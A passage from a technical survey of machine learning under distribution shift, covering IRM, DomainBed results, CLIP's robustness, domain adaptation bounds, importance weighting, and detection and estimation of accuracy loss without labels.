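In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study how many environments IRM needs. When the inputs are a linear function of stable and unstable features, IRM finds the best stable predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, its solution relies on unstable features. If images from different hospitals varied in 100 such dimensions, IRM would need more than 100 hospitals. The paper also proves that when the function is non-linear, a predictor can come close to satisfying the IRM objective and behave almost perfectly on the training environments, yet match ERM's predictions on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. IRM's objective therefore does not rule out such a predictor, but training might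 still find a better one.

### Learning from pairs

Matching pairs show more directly what a model should ignore. Two photographs of the same bird against different backgrounds have the same label, so the differences between them should not affect the prediction. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs with features from a fixed network. It subtracts one member's features from the other's in each pair and finds the few directions in which these differences are largest. It then removes those directions from all the data and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

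Their theory assumes that the features split into a stable part, which has the same relation to the label everywhere, and an unstable part. Let w be the classifier's weights and w_U their component in the unstable directions. Bai and colleagues introduce a bridge distribution B, which takes its labels and stable features from P but its unstable features from Q, given those labels and stable features. With R for risk, measured by the logistic loss, they prove that

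R_Q(w) ≤ R_P(w) + |R_Q(w) − R_B(w)| + ρ · ‖w_U‖

R_P(w) is the source risk. The second term, the bridge covariate shift, is the effect of stable features changing in frequency, for example when a species that is hard to recognise becomes common. The last term bounds the direct unstable shift, such as a change of backgrounds. ρ limits how far the unstable features move along any one direction (as a root mean square), and ‖w_U‖ measures how much the classifier relies on them. If ρ is 4 and ‖w_U‖ is 0.5, the unstable shift can raise the loss by up to 2, while random guessing gives a loss of only 0.69. Reducing ‖w_U‖ to 0.05 limits the increase to 0.2.

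Removing directions can raise the source risk, because unstable features are often useful on P, as the background was for the birds. It also doesn't guarantee a small bridge term. The error from estimating the unstable directions shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, but only if the pairs cover all the relevant changes. Bai and colleagues tested this on photographs of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were correlated with the label. Accuracy on the worst group was 20.4% with ERM, 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, 43.8% with 256 pairs that varied only the object, and 71.9% with 128 of each.

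Pairs and group labels can partly substitute for each other. On a version of Waterbirds, adding 240 pairs raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 79.8% without pairs and 81.9% with them.

### How much do special objectives help in general?

Most of these successes are on datasets where the researchers knew which feature was misleading. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods more broadly. Its testbed, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets, each divided into several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They ran nine methods with 20 random choices of settings each and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

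The table shows average accuracy across all seven datasets, and accuracy on one of them, coloured digits, where the relation between colour and label varies by domain. "Source" and "target" indicate which data was used to choose the settings.

| Method | All, source | All, target | Digits, source | Digits, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
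| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat the overall average accuracy of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by more than one percentage point, however they chose the settings. ERM also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, which they attribute to a larger network, random alterations of the training images, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They add that the specialised methods might improve with the same care.

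The results on coloured digits partly explain the disappointment. IRM was 12 points better than ERM when the team could choose its settings using labels from the hidden domain, and no better when it couldn't. A method that can ignore colour may still be of little use if nobody can tell, before the shift, which settings make it do so. Group DRO had a different problem. Its groups were the training domains, so its worst-case guarantee covered only mixtures of them, and a hidden domain of sketches is not a mixture of photographs and cartoons.

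CORAL and three of the other methods make the features look alike in every training domain. CORAL matches their means and covariances, while domain-adversarial networks train the features until a second network can't predict which domain an image came from. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, point out that the theory behind the adversarial approach requires aligning P with Q, but before a shift we can only align the source domains with each other. Their bound for this case still contains a distance between Q and distributions related to the sources. Alignment can even reduce accuracy when class frequencies differ between domains. If 10% of images from one hospital show tumours and 50% from another do, a classifier on perfectly aligned features must predict tumours equally often at both, so its error rates at the two hospitals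 must add up to at least 40%.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests another reason for DomainBed's results: adding a penalty to the training loss can leave the loss itself higher than necessary, which hurts accuracy on both P and Q. It therefore proposes minimising the penalty only among models that already fit the training data as well as ERM.

Bai and colleagues later found larger differences between objectives when they trained models with eight of them, including ERM, on features from the image-caption model CLIP. On coloured digits, ERM was 17.0% accurate after the colours reversed, while six of the seven other objectives scored between 30.9% and 65.3%. On the worst group of Waterbirds, only group DRO and a method that trains on blends of examples were clearly better than ERM, by about 27 points each. Practical IRM was 5 points worse than ERM. The team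 chose settings using group labels for the birds and held-out colour environments for the digits, so the comparison is closer to DomainBed's "target" columns than to its "source" columns. Special objectives can therefore help a great deal when developers know what will change and can test for it, but DomainBed's results give little reason to expect a gain otherwise.

### Broader training data

CLIP itself showed a larger and more general improvement. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the original CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned images, lose about 6 points, half the usual drop. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the amount of data, the kind of data, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model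 for matching each image with its own caption. The study compared models by effective robustness, which is how far a model lies above the line for standard ImageNet models.

To test whether captions made CLIP robust, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained some models on the images with this text and others on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both sets of models fell close to the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift, and neither approached CLIP's robustness. The researchers then used a more varied set of 15 million Flickr images. They trained a network first on the images alone and then on class names found in the captions. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection, and had similar effective robustness. Changing the prompts raised effective robustness only by lowering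 accuracy, and contrastive losses without captions produced little or no effective robustness on ImageNet. The amount of data could not explain CLIP's robustness either, since training on less of the same data only moves a model along the line.

This leaves the kind of data as the main cause. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) supports this conclusion and also found that, when the quantity and diversity of data were held equal, accurate vision-language models were less robust than accurate conventional classifiers. Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to diversity, but they inferred this by elimination and did not vary diversity separately from the other differences between datasets.

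The main objection is that a web-scale collection may contain images much like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined this for ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. From about 200 million training images, they removed the 8.3 million that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% expected of a model trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy.

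Near-copies thus explain little, but the remaining images included many drawings of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* measured how much those drawings contribute by separating photographs from renditions. Each training set in the table held 57 million images.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
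| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely reduced accuracy on photographs. Renditions did not bring a similar gain on new kinds of photographs, where the model trained only on photographs was as robust as the one trained on random web images. Diverse data helps most when it includes examples like those in the new distribution Q, though a modest number of them can be enough. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

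Further training for one kind of robustness may also undo some of this benefit. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models, including six CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist deliberate changes to individual pixels. These six models did worse than standard CLIP on two kinds of unaltered photographs. They scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier networks misclassified but people get about 90% right, and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a sticker naming something else. Fine-tuning itself may be part of the reason, since Fang and colleagues cite evidence that a pretrained model's effective robustness declines almost steadily as it is fine-tuned. SigLIP2, a newer family of models, did best overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training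 data may be the reason, but SigLIP2 also uses a different loss, and they did not test the two separately.

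## What can be proved about a model that is not updated?

Learning theory offers firm guarantees when the data do not change. Suppose a developer picks the best of |H| classifiers using n examples from P. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the standard result: with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's error rate on fresh data from P exceeds its error rate on those examples by at most

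√( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, this margin is 2.3 percentage points. The proof assumes that the examples and the later cases come from the same distribution, so a guarantee for Q requires a further assumption about how Q relates to P. A guarantee is useful only if the bound it gives is small. An upper bound of 100% on an error rate is true of every model, and theorists call such a bound vacuous.

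### Source error, divergence and λ

Much of the theory builds on a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the class of yes-or-no classifiers from which the model h comes, and let dis_P(g, g′) be the probability that two classifiers g and g′ disagree on an input from P. Then every h in H satisfies

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½d(P,Q) + λ

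- ½d(P,Q) is the largest value of |dis_Q(g, g′) − dis_P(g, g′)| over all pairs g, g′ in H.
- λ is the smallest value of err_P(g) + err_Q(g) over all g in H.

d(P,Q) is the HΔH-divergence, which depends only on the inputs and is large if some pair of classifiers in H disagrees much more often on one distribution than on the other. λ is small if a single classifier in H does well on both.

The proof compares h with the classifier g that attains λ:

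1. err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(g) + dis_Q(h, g), because wherever h is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two disagree.
2. dis_Q(h, g) ≤ dis_P(h, g) + ½d(P,Q), by the definition of the divergence.
3. dis_P(h, g) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(g), because wherever the two disagree, one of them is wrong.

Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound, since err_P(g) + err_Q(g) = λ.

A small example shows how loose the bound can be. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. Each classifier predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The true threshold is 0.8 on both distributions, and the model has learned 0.9. It is wrong only between 0.8 and 0.9, so its error is 0.1 on both. The true threshold makes no errors, so λ = 0. Classifiers with thresholds of 0 and 0.5 disagree on half the inputs from P and none from Q, so ½d(P,Q) = 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.1 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.6, six times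 the model's actual error on Q.

The bound is loose because it takes the maximum over all pairs in H, including pairs with a threshold of 0, which anyone who had seen the source data would rule out. The model and the true rule disagree only between 0.8 and 0.9, where P and Q have the same density.

Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, therefore compare the model only with classifiers whose source error is at most some r. In the example, r = 0.1 leaves the thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9. P and Q agree on that interval, so the divergence is zero, and with the best choice of its free constants the bound falls to 0.1. At r = 0.2, however, every threshold above 1 also qualifies, because P has no inputs there and raising the threshold past 1 adds no source error. The divergence is then large again. If r is too small, it may exclude the classifier that attains λ.

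Wang and Mao also refine the divergence itself. They fix the model as one member of each pair and use a restricted form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. Their simplest bound replaces ½d(P,Q) with √(2D). In the threshold example, D is 0.75 and this bound is 1.3, which is vacuous. A sharper version in the same theorem gives 0.69, still above the original 0.6. So all of the improvement in this example comes from restricting the comparison to classifiers with low source error.

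Every version contains λ or a similar term. Estimating λ requires measuring err_Q(g), which requires labels from Q. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues observe that anyone with enough of these labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. Wang and Mao show that one can replace λ with the error that the ideal rule for one distribution makes on the other, but that error also depends on how Q is labelled.

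The divergence is easier to estimate because this requires only unlabelled inputs. One trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the more accurate it is, the larger the divergence. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues did this for the task of classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target. They assumed λ was negligible, since words of praise are much the same for all products. Sources with a larger divergence from the clothing reviews did lead to higher error on them.

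The numbers themselves meant little. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above 0.5. It was also an underestimate, because finding the classifier that best separates the two sets of inputs is computationally intractable. The full bound adds a margin for estimating the divergence from m unlabelled inputs per distribution:

4 √( (2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Here V was 1,601. With about 6,000 reviews per product, the margin is about 9, while the worst possible error is 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews. The team left the margin out and wrote that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical results.

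### Two worlds with the same data

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no learner can avoid λ by using the unlabelled target inputs during training. They constructed two possible worlds in which the learner receives identical data but the correct answers are opposite.

In this example, 2,000 points are equally spaced on a line from 0 to 1. The source distribution P is uniform on every second point, and the target distribution Q is uniform on the points in between. All source labels are 0. In world A all target labels are 1, and in world B they are all 0. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both worlds, so a learner cannot tell which one it is in. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates on Q in the two worlds add up to 100%, so one of them is at least 50%, however many examples the learner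 has.

Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no input occurs under both P and Q, so no input's relation to the label can change between them. The divergence is also tiny. Any interval contains at most one more point from one distribution than from the other, so ½d(P,Q) is 0.001 for thresholds. The worlds differ in λ, which is 0 in world B and about 1 in world A. In world A, a model that always predicts 0 has an error of 0 on P and 1 on Q, and the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues is also about 1. The bound is loose for the thresholds at 0.8 and 0.9, but no general improvement could remove λ from it.

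A small λ isn't enough either if the divergence is large. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and let Q be uniform on [0.9, 1]. The best threshold for P is 0.7. It predicts 0 for every input above 0.7, so it is wrong on 10% of inputs from P and on all inputs from Q. If the source data is reweighted to resemble Q, only the inputs above 0.9 count. Their labels are all 1, so the best threshold then predicts 1 for everything in Q.

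| Training | Error if Q's labels are 1 | Error if Q's labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on P | 100% | 0% |
| Reweighted to resemble Q | 0% | 100% |

λ is 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so it doesn't favour either method. As described, the second case breaks covariate shift, because source and target inputs above 0.9 have different labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues repair this by interleaving the source and target points above 0.9, as in the first construction. Covariate shift then holds in both cases, and the learner still cannot tell them apart.

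It is reasonable to use distributions that share no inputs, because samples of complex data often share none. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input hardly ever appears in both samples, so almost any data are consistent with covariate shift.

Several assumptions break the tie. If the divergence and λ are both small, the bound guarantees success even for a model trained only on P. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, also list Lipschitz conditions, which limit how quickly the label can change between nearby inputs. In world A the label flips over a distance of 1/2,000, so a Lipschitz constant below 2,000 would rule that world out. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that guarantees under covariate shift require either strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples. Labels from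 Q break the tie directly, and an algorithm that may refuse to predict on unfamiliar inputs can avoid guessing. The remaining possibility is overlap, where every kind of input in Q also occurs in P, so the source labels cover it.

### Weighting the source data

With covariate shift and overlap, labelled data from P are enough to work out the risk on Q. Let p and q be the densities of the inputs, and let r(x) be the model's expected loss at input x, which is the same on both distributions because the labels follow the same rule. Define the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), also called the density ratio. Then

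risk on Q = ∫ r(x) q(x) dx = ∫ r(x) w(x) p(x) dx = E_P[w(X) · loss]

So an average of source losses, each multiplied by its weight, estimates the target risk without labels from Q. Importance weighting trains a model to minimise that average.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. For losses between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted average is at most E_P[w²]/n_P. The weights always average 1 on P, so their second moment E_P[w²] is 1 when P and Q are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose 90% of the customers in P live in the countryside and 10% in cities, and Q reverses this. Rural customers get a weight of 1/9 and urban customers a weight of 9, so the second moment is 0.9/81 + 0.1 × 81 ≈ 8.1. With 10,000 source examples, the standard error is at most about 2.8 percentage points, compared with at most 1 point without shift. About 1,200 examples without shift would give the same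 2.8-point bound.

The second moment can grow very quickly with the number of variables. If the variance of a normal distribution increases by 50%, the second moment is only 1.155. If the same thing happens in 100 independent directions, it is 1.155 to the 100th power, or about 1.8 million. If the variance doubles, the second moment is infinite even in one direction, because rare source inputs in the tails get enormous weights. Capping the weights helps when the second moment is finite. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) cites a proof that, in this case, kernel ridge regression with capped weights, a flexible method for fitting curves, reaches the best possible rate.

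Weighting cannot account for errors on inputs where P has no mass. In the threshold example, P has no inputs above 1, but half of Q lies there. The weighted source error is 0.1, which matches the model's error on Q only because the same threshold still applies above 1. If the true labels switched back to 1 above 1.2, the model's error on Q would be 0.4, but the weighted estimate would still be 0.1. Without assumptions about the labels above 1, the error on Q could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6.

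### Correcting for badly estimated weights

Real weights are unknown, and errors in estimating them carry over into the estimated risk. A doubly robust estimator reduces this problem by adding a pilot model f₀, which is fitted to the source data and predicts the label. The estimator uses f₀'s predictions as substitute labels for the target inputs, then corrects them with real source labels. With squared loss and estimated weights ŵ, the estimated risk of a candidate model f is

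average over target inputs of (f₀(x) − f(x))²
+ average over source examples of ŵ(x) · [ (y − f(x))² − (f₀(x) − f(x))² ]

Only one of the two estimates, the weights or f₀, needs to be right. If the weights are right, the second line cancels the error from using substitute labels. If f₀ is right, the second line averages to the same constant for every f, so wrong weights don't affect which candidate is chosen.

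Lee and Ma proved the first bounds for this method that hold at a finite sample size. The part of the excess risk that comes from wrong estimates is at most

4 · (error of ŵ) · (error of f₀)

where both errors are root-mean-square errors on P. Importance weighting has a term proportional to the error of ŵ alone. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), which is slow, their product shrinks like n^(−1/2). At 10,000 examples that is a factor of 0.01, where the weights alone would contribute a factor of 0.1. For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, Lee and Ma prove that the whole excess risk shrinks like 1/n, up to a logarithm, however inaccurate the two estimates are, provided the estimated weights are bounded.

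These theorems assume that the class of models contains the true regression function, which gives the average label for each input. Under that assumption, ordinary training on P already targets the right function. Lee and Ma note that weighting brings its remarkable gains when the model is misspecified, a case their theorems don't cover. The constants are also large. With estimated weights of up to 9, pilot predictions between −1 and 1, a million examples from each distribution and 95% confidence, one of the sampling terms in the general bound is already 0.69, while always predicting 0 has an excess risk of at most 1. The theorem therefore explains why the doubly robust method should beat plain weighting as data accumulate, but it doesn't certify the accuracy of any particular model.

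### Which bounds give useful numbers for neural networks?

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 published bounds in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. None of the original papers had computed the value of its whole bound, and 22 of the bounds contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels.

They then computed four bounds on two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and reading chest X-rays. They designed both tasks to favour the theory. Each task mixed two image collections in different proportions for P and Q, which guaranteed covariate shift and overlap and kept the largest weight to about 11. They also assumed that the weights were known exactly. All four bounds were still above 1 in their basic form.

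The weighted bound shows why. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of networks whose parameters are drawn at random around the trained ones:

average error on Q ≤ (weighted source error)/γ + w_max · (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)n)

Here γ is a constant between 0 and 1, w_max is the largest weight, and n is the number of source examples used to compute the bound. KL measures how far the distribution of parameters after training is from one chosen beforehand. Training moves a network's parameters a long way, so KL is large, and it is multiplied by w_max. With γ = ½, n = 40,000, δ = 5% and a KL of 2,000, the second term is 0.10 without any shift and 1.10 when the largest weight is 11.

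To reduce KL, Breitholtz and Johansson trained the network for one pass on part of the source data and centred the first distribution on the result. They then continued training on all the data and computed the bound on the part they had initially held back. In the formula above, lowering KL from 2,000 to 100 lowers the second term from 1.10 to 0.06. In their experiments, the weighted bound became informative and was the tightest of those that didn't require target labels. It still applies to random networks near the trained one, not to the network a developer would deploy. Stopping training when the bound was lowest did not give the lowest error on Q.

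Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtained informative bounds for individual networks and real shifts. They start from an identity. If y* is the true labelling rule, then

err_Q(h) = err_P(h) + [dis_Q(h, y*) − dis_P(h, y*)]

The bracketed term is unknown because y* is unknown on Q. The method therefore trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs as much as possible, then substitutes the critic for y*. The critic is a linear function of the network's features or of its output scores. The bound also adds a sampling margin of √( (n_P + 4u) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P u) ), where u is the number of unlabelled target inputs. This margin is 3.4 points at 99% confidence when n_P and u are both 10,000.

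The bound holds if the critic makes the shift look at least as harmful as it really is. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because real labelling rules aren't chosen to make a particular model fail. But apart from the sampling margin, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so nobody can confirm it without target labels. In world A, where the source and target points alternate, no threshold can disagree with the model much more on Q than on P, so the bound would be close to 0 even though the true error would be 100%. For the thresholds at 0.8 and 0.9, a critic at 1.5 gives the earlier value of 0.6 again.

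The assumption did well in experiments on 11 image datasets. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, the bound held in every case when the critic used the network's features and in 98.9% of cases when it used the output scores. The average gap between the bound and the true error was 28 points with features and 15 points with output scores. These bounds are informative but often too loose to decide whether a model is good enough. Some test sets had as few as 68 images, for which the sampling margin alone is at least 18 points.

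The bound is less reliable after domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart. If a critic's rate of disagreement with the model is 50 percentage points higher on target inputs than on source inputs, that disagreement can be used to tell the two apart with 75% accuracy. The training therefore removes such critics, whether or not the model is accurate on Q. With output scores, the bound held in only 75% of cases after this training.

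Both studies used networks no larger than ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, so they provide little evidence about models with billions. The divergence bounds have mainly been used to design training methods. Domain-adversarial training was derived from the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. It lowers the source error and an estimate of the divergence together. On Office-Home, a set of object images in four styles, Wang and Mao list an average target accuracy of 46.1% without adaptation, 57.6% for the original domain-adversarial network and 70.2% for the best version of their own method. Neither method controls λ, which may grow as the features change. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that the covariate shift assumption can hold for the original inputs but fail for the learned features.

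Success on such benchmarks doesn't confirm the theorem behind a method either. The proof of the bound for f-DAL, an earlier method, needs an absolute value in the divergence, but f-DAL reached 68.5% accuracy on Office-Home with a training procedure that left it out. When Wang and Mao put the absolute value back into training, the estimated divergence exploded.

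## How soon can a loss be noticed and measured without labels?

Unless engineers retrain a model on a fixed schedule, repair starts only after someone notices that the data have changed. Labels from Q may take weeks to arrive, but the inputs are available immediately. Monitoring methods therefore check the inputs for a shift, and some also use the inputs to estimate how much accuracy the model has lost.

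### The delay before an alarm

The classical theory assumes that we know the densities p and q of P and Q, and that the stream changes from P to Q at an unknown time. Its standard detector is the cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM. As *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) sets out, CUSUM keeps a score S, which starts at zero and changes with each new example x:

new S = max(0, S + ln(q(x)/p(x)))

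The detector raises an alarm when the score S reaches a threshold. Before the shift, the logarithm is negative on average, so S keeps falling back to zero. After the shift, the logarithm's average is positive and equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of Q from P, measured in nats. S therefore takes roughly threshold/D examples to climb from zero to the threshold.

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but the delay longer. Let γ be the mean number of examples until a false alarm when no shift occurs. A threshold of ln γ is high enough to guarantee this value, according to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), so

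delay ≈ (ln γ)/D

The statistician Gary Lorden formulated the problem this way in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024). Lorden judged detectors by their worst-case delay over all possible times of the shift and all possible data before it, and showed that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this standard as γ grows. Later work proved that it is optimal for every γ.

With one false alarm per million examples and a divergence of 0.01 nats, ln γ is 13.8 and the delay is about 1,400 examples. That divergence is small, about what results when the frequency of a yes-or-no feature rises from 50% to 57%. Allowing one false alarm per billion examples instead raises the delay by half, to about 2,100. But if the frequency rises only half as far, the delay is four times as long. The formula is accurate only for very large γ. For normally distributed data with the same D and γ, a threshold of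 about 9 is enough and the delay is closer to 800.

D measures divergence only in the data the detector receives. If it receives only inputs, a pure concept shift leaves D at zero and the detector cannot find it. In practice, q is also unknown in advance, and a monitor built for one kind of change may be slow to detect another. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) therefore proposes a monitor that keeps updating its estimate of the change. It places notional bets that new examples will differ from a calibration set, and its winnings measure the evidence for a shift. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the monitor can revise its bets without causing extra false alarms. This guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set. On three datasets, including one from software that writes up medical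 visits, such monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many shifts that a monitor can detect do little harm. If D is measured over inputs and labels together, a model's error rates on P and Q can differ by at most √(D/2). For a divergence of 0.01, this limit is 7 percentage points, and the actual difference may be zero. For a divergence of 0.0001, the limit is 0.7 points, but CUSUM would still detect the shift after about 140,000 examples. At Instacart's volume of scans, an ideal detector could raise an alarm over this shift within hours.

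*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor meant to ignore such changes. D3M samples many plausible variants of the model's last layer and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model. Repeating this on held-out source data gives the normal range. D3M raises an alarm if the rate on new inputs exceeds, say, 95% of the source values, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% per check when nothing has changed. Its guarantees under shift require assumptions about the shift and the true labels. If a concept shift made the model wrong on familiar inputs, the variants would still agree with it and D3M would not raise an alarm.

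A few labels remove the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls a shift harmful when the model's average risk since deployment exceeds its source risk by more than a chosen tolerance. The method labels the unlabelled inputs with another model, then uses the few real labels to correct the bias of these substitutes. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however poor the substitute labels are.

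Averaging risk over all the steps since deployment also delays detection. Suppose a model runs for 1,000 steps at its normal risk, which then jumps by 32 points, the size of Instacart's loss. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average takes another 186 steps to cross the limit, even if every label is available.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the model's average confidence, the mean probability it assigns to its own predictions. This estimate is too high when the model is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses source labels to reduce the problem. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's source accuracy. The estimate is then the share of target inputs above the same threshold. For example, if a model has 90% source accuracy, the threshold is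 set so that 90% of source examples lie above it. If 78% of target inputs lie above it, the estimated target accuracy is 78%.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead compares pairs of neural networks. Two networks' agreement is the share of inputs on which they predict the same label, so measuring it requires no labels. Where accuracies on P and Q lie on a line on the probit scale, agreement usually does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. One can therefore fit a line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy on Q from accuracy on P. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on the old test, it predicts 88.6% on the new one, while the line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

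The best version of the method also uses each network's agreement with the others on target inputs. The table shows this version's mean error over many networks, in percentage points.

| Shift | R² of agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Another rebuilt CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
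| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tumour images (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

In the last two rows neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line, so a user could tell from agreement, without labels, that the estimates are unreliable. ATC has no such check. The check can still miss errors. On CIFAR-10.2 agreement follows a line almost perfectly, but the slope differs from that of the accuracy line, and the resulting estimate is 4 points too high for a network with 95% accuracy on the old test.

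The method works only for neural networks. Baek and colleagues found that the two lines do not match for random forests, nearest neighbours and other conventional classifiers. The method also needs at least three networks, but these can be versions saved during a single training run. With such versions, the method's mean error was 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet.

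Users who need a cautious estimate can use Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, Dis², which relies on a critic trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, noticed that these aims conflict where the two distributions overlap, because the critic is trained to do both on similar inputs. This tends to make the critic overly pessimistic. ODD also trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and gives less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. For a given critic, ODD's bound is no tighter in theory than Dis², so the gain comes from finding a better critic.

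Mishra and Liu compared the methods on image benchmarks. These results are for networks trained without domain-adversarial methods.

| Method | Mean error (points) | Share of estimates not above true accuracy | Mean size of overestimates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% | 11.9 |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 8.2 |
| Dis², features | 28.4 | 100% | none |
| Dis², output scores | 15.3 | 99% | 1.7 |
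| ODD, features | 25.4 | 99% | 3.1 |
| ODD, output scores | 11.9 | 93% | 2.9 |

ATC has the smallest mean error but is usually too optimistic. ODD with output scores is 3 points more accurate than Dis², but it held in only 93% of cases. This is below the 99% confidence level in the theorem, whose assumptions must therefore sometimes fail. One assumption is that where source and target inputs overlap, the model is wrong no more often on target inputs than on source inputs. A concept shift can violate this. Like Dis², ODD is less reliable after domain-adversarial training. With output scores, it held in only 73% of cases after such training, and its overestimates averaged 7.4 points.

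### Certified error or refusal

Every estimate so far depends only on source data and target inputs, so it would be the same for two targets with identical inputs and opposite labels. Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced, replaces the estimate with a certificate or a refusal. The algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, then either rejects or outputs a classifier. In the basic version, one unknown rule from a known class labels both distributions. The algorithm must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

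- Soundness: if it outputs a classifier, the classifier's error on Q is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it does not reject.

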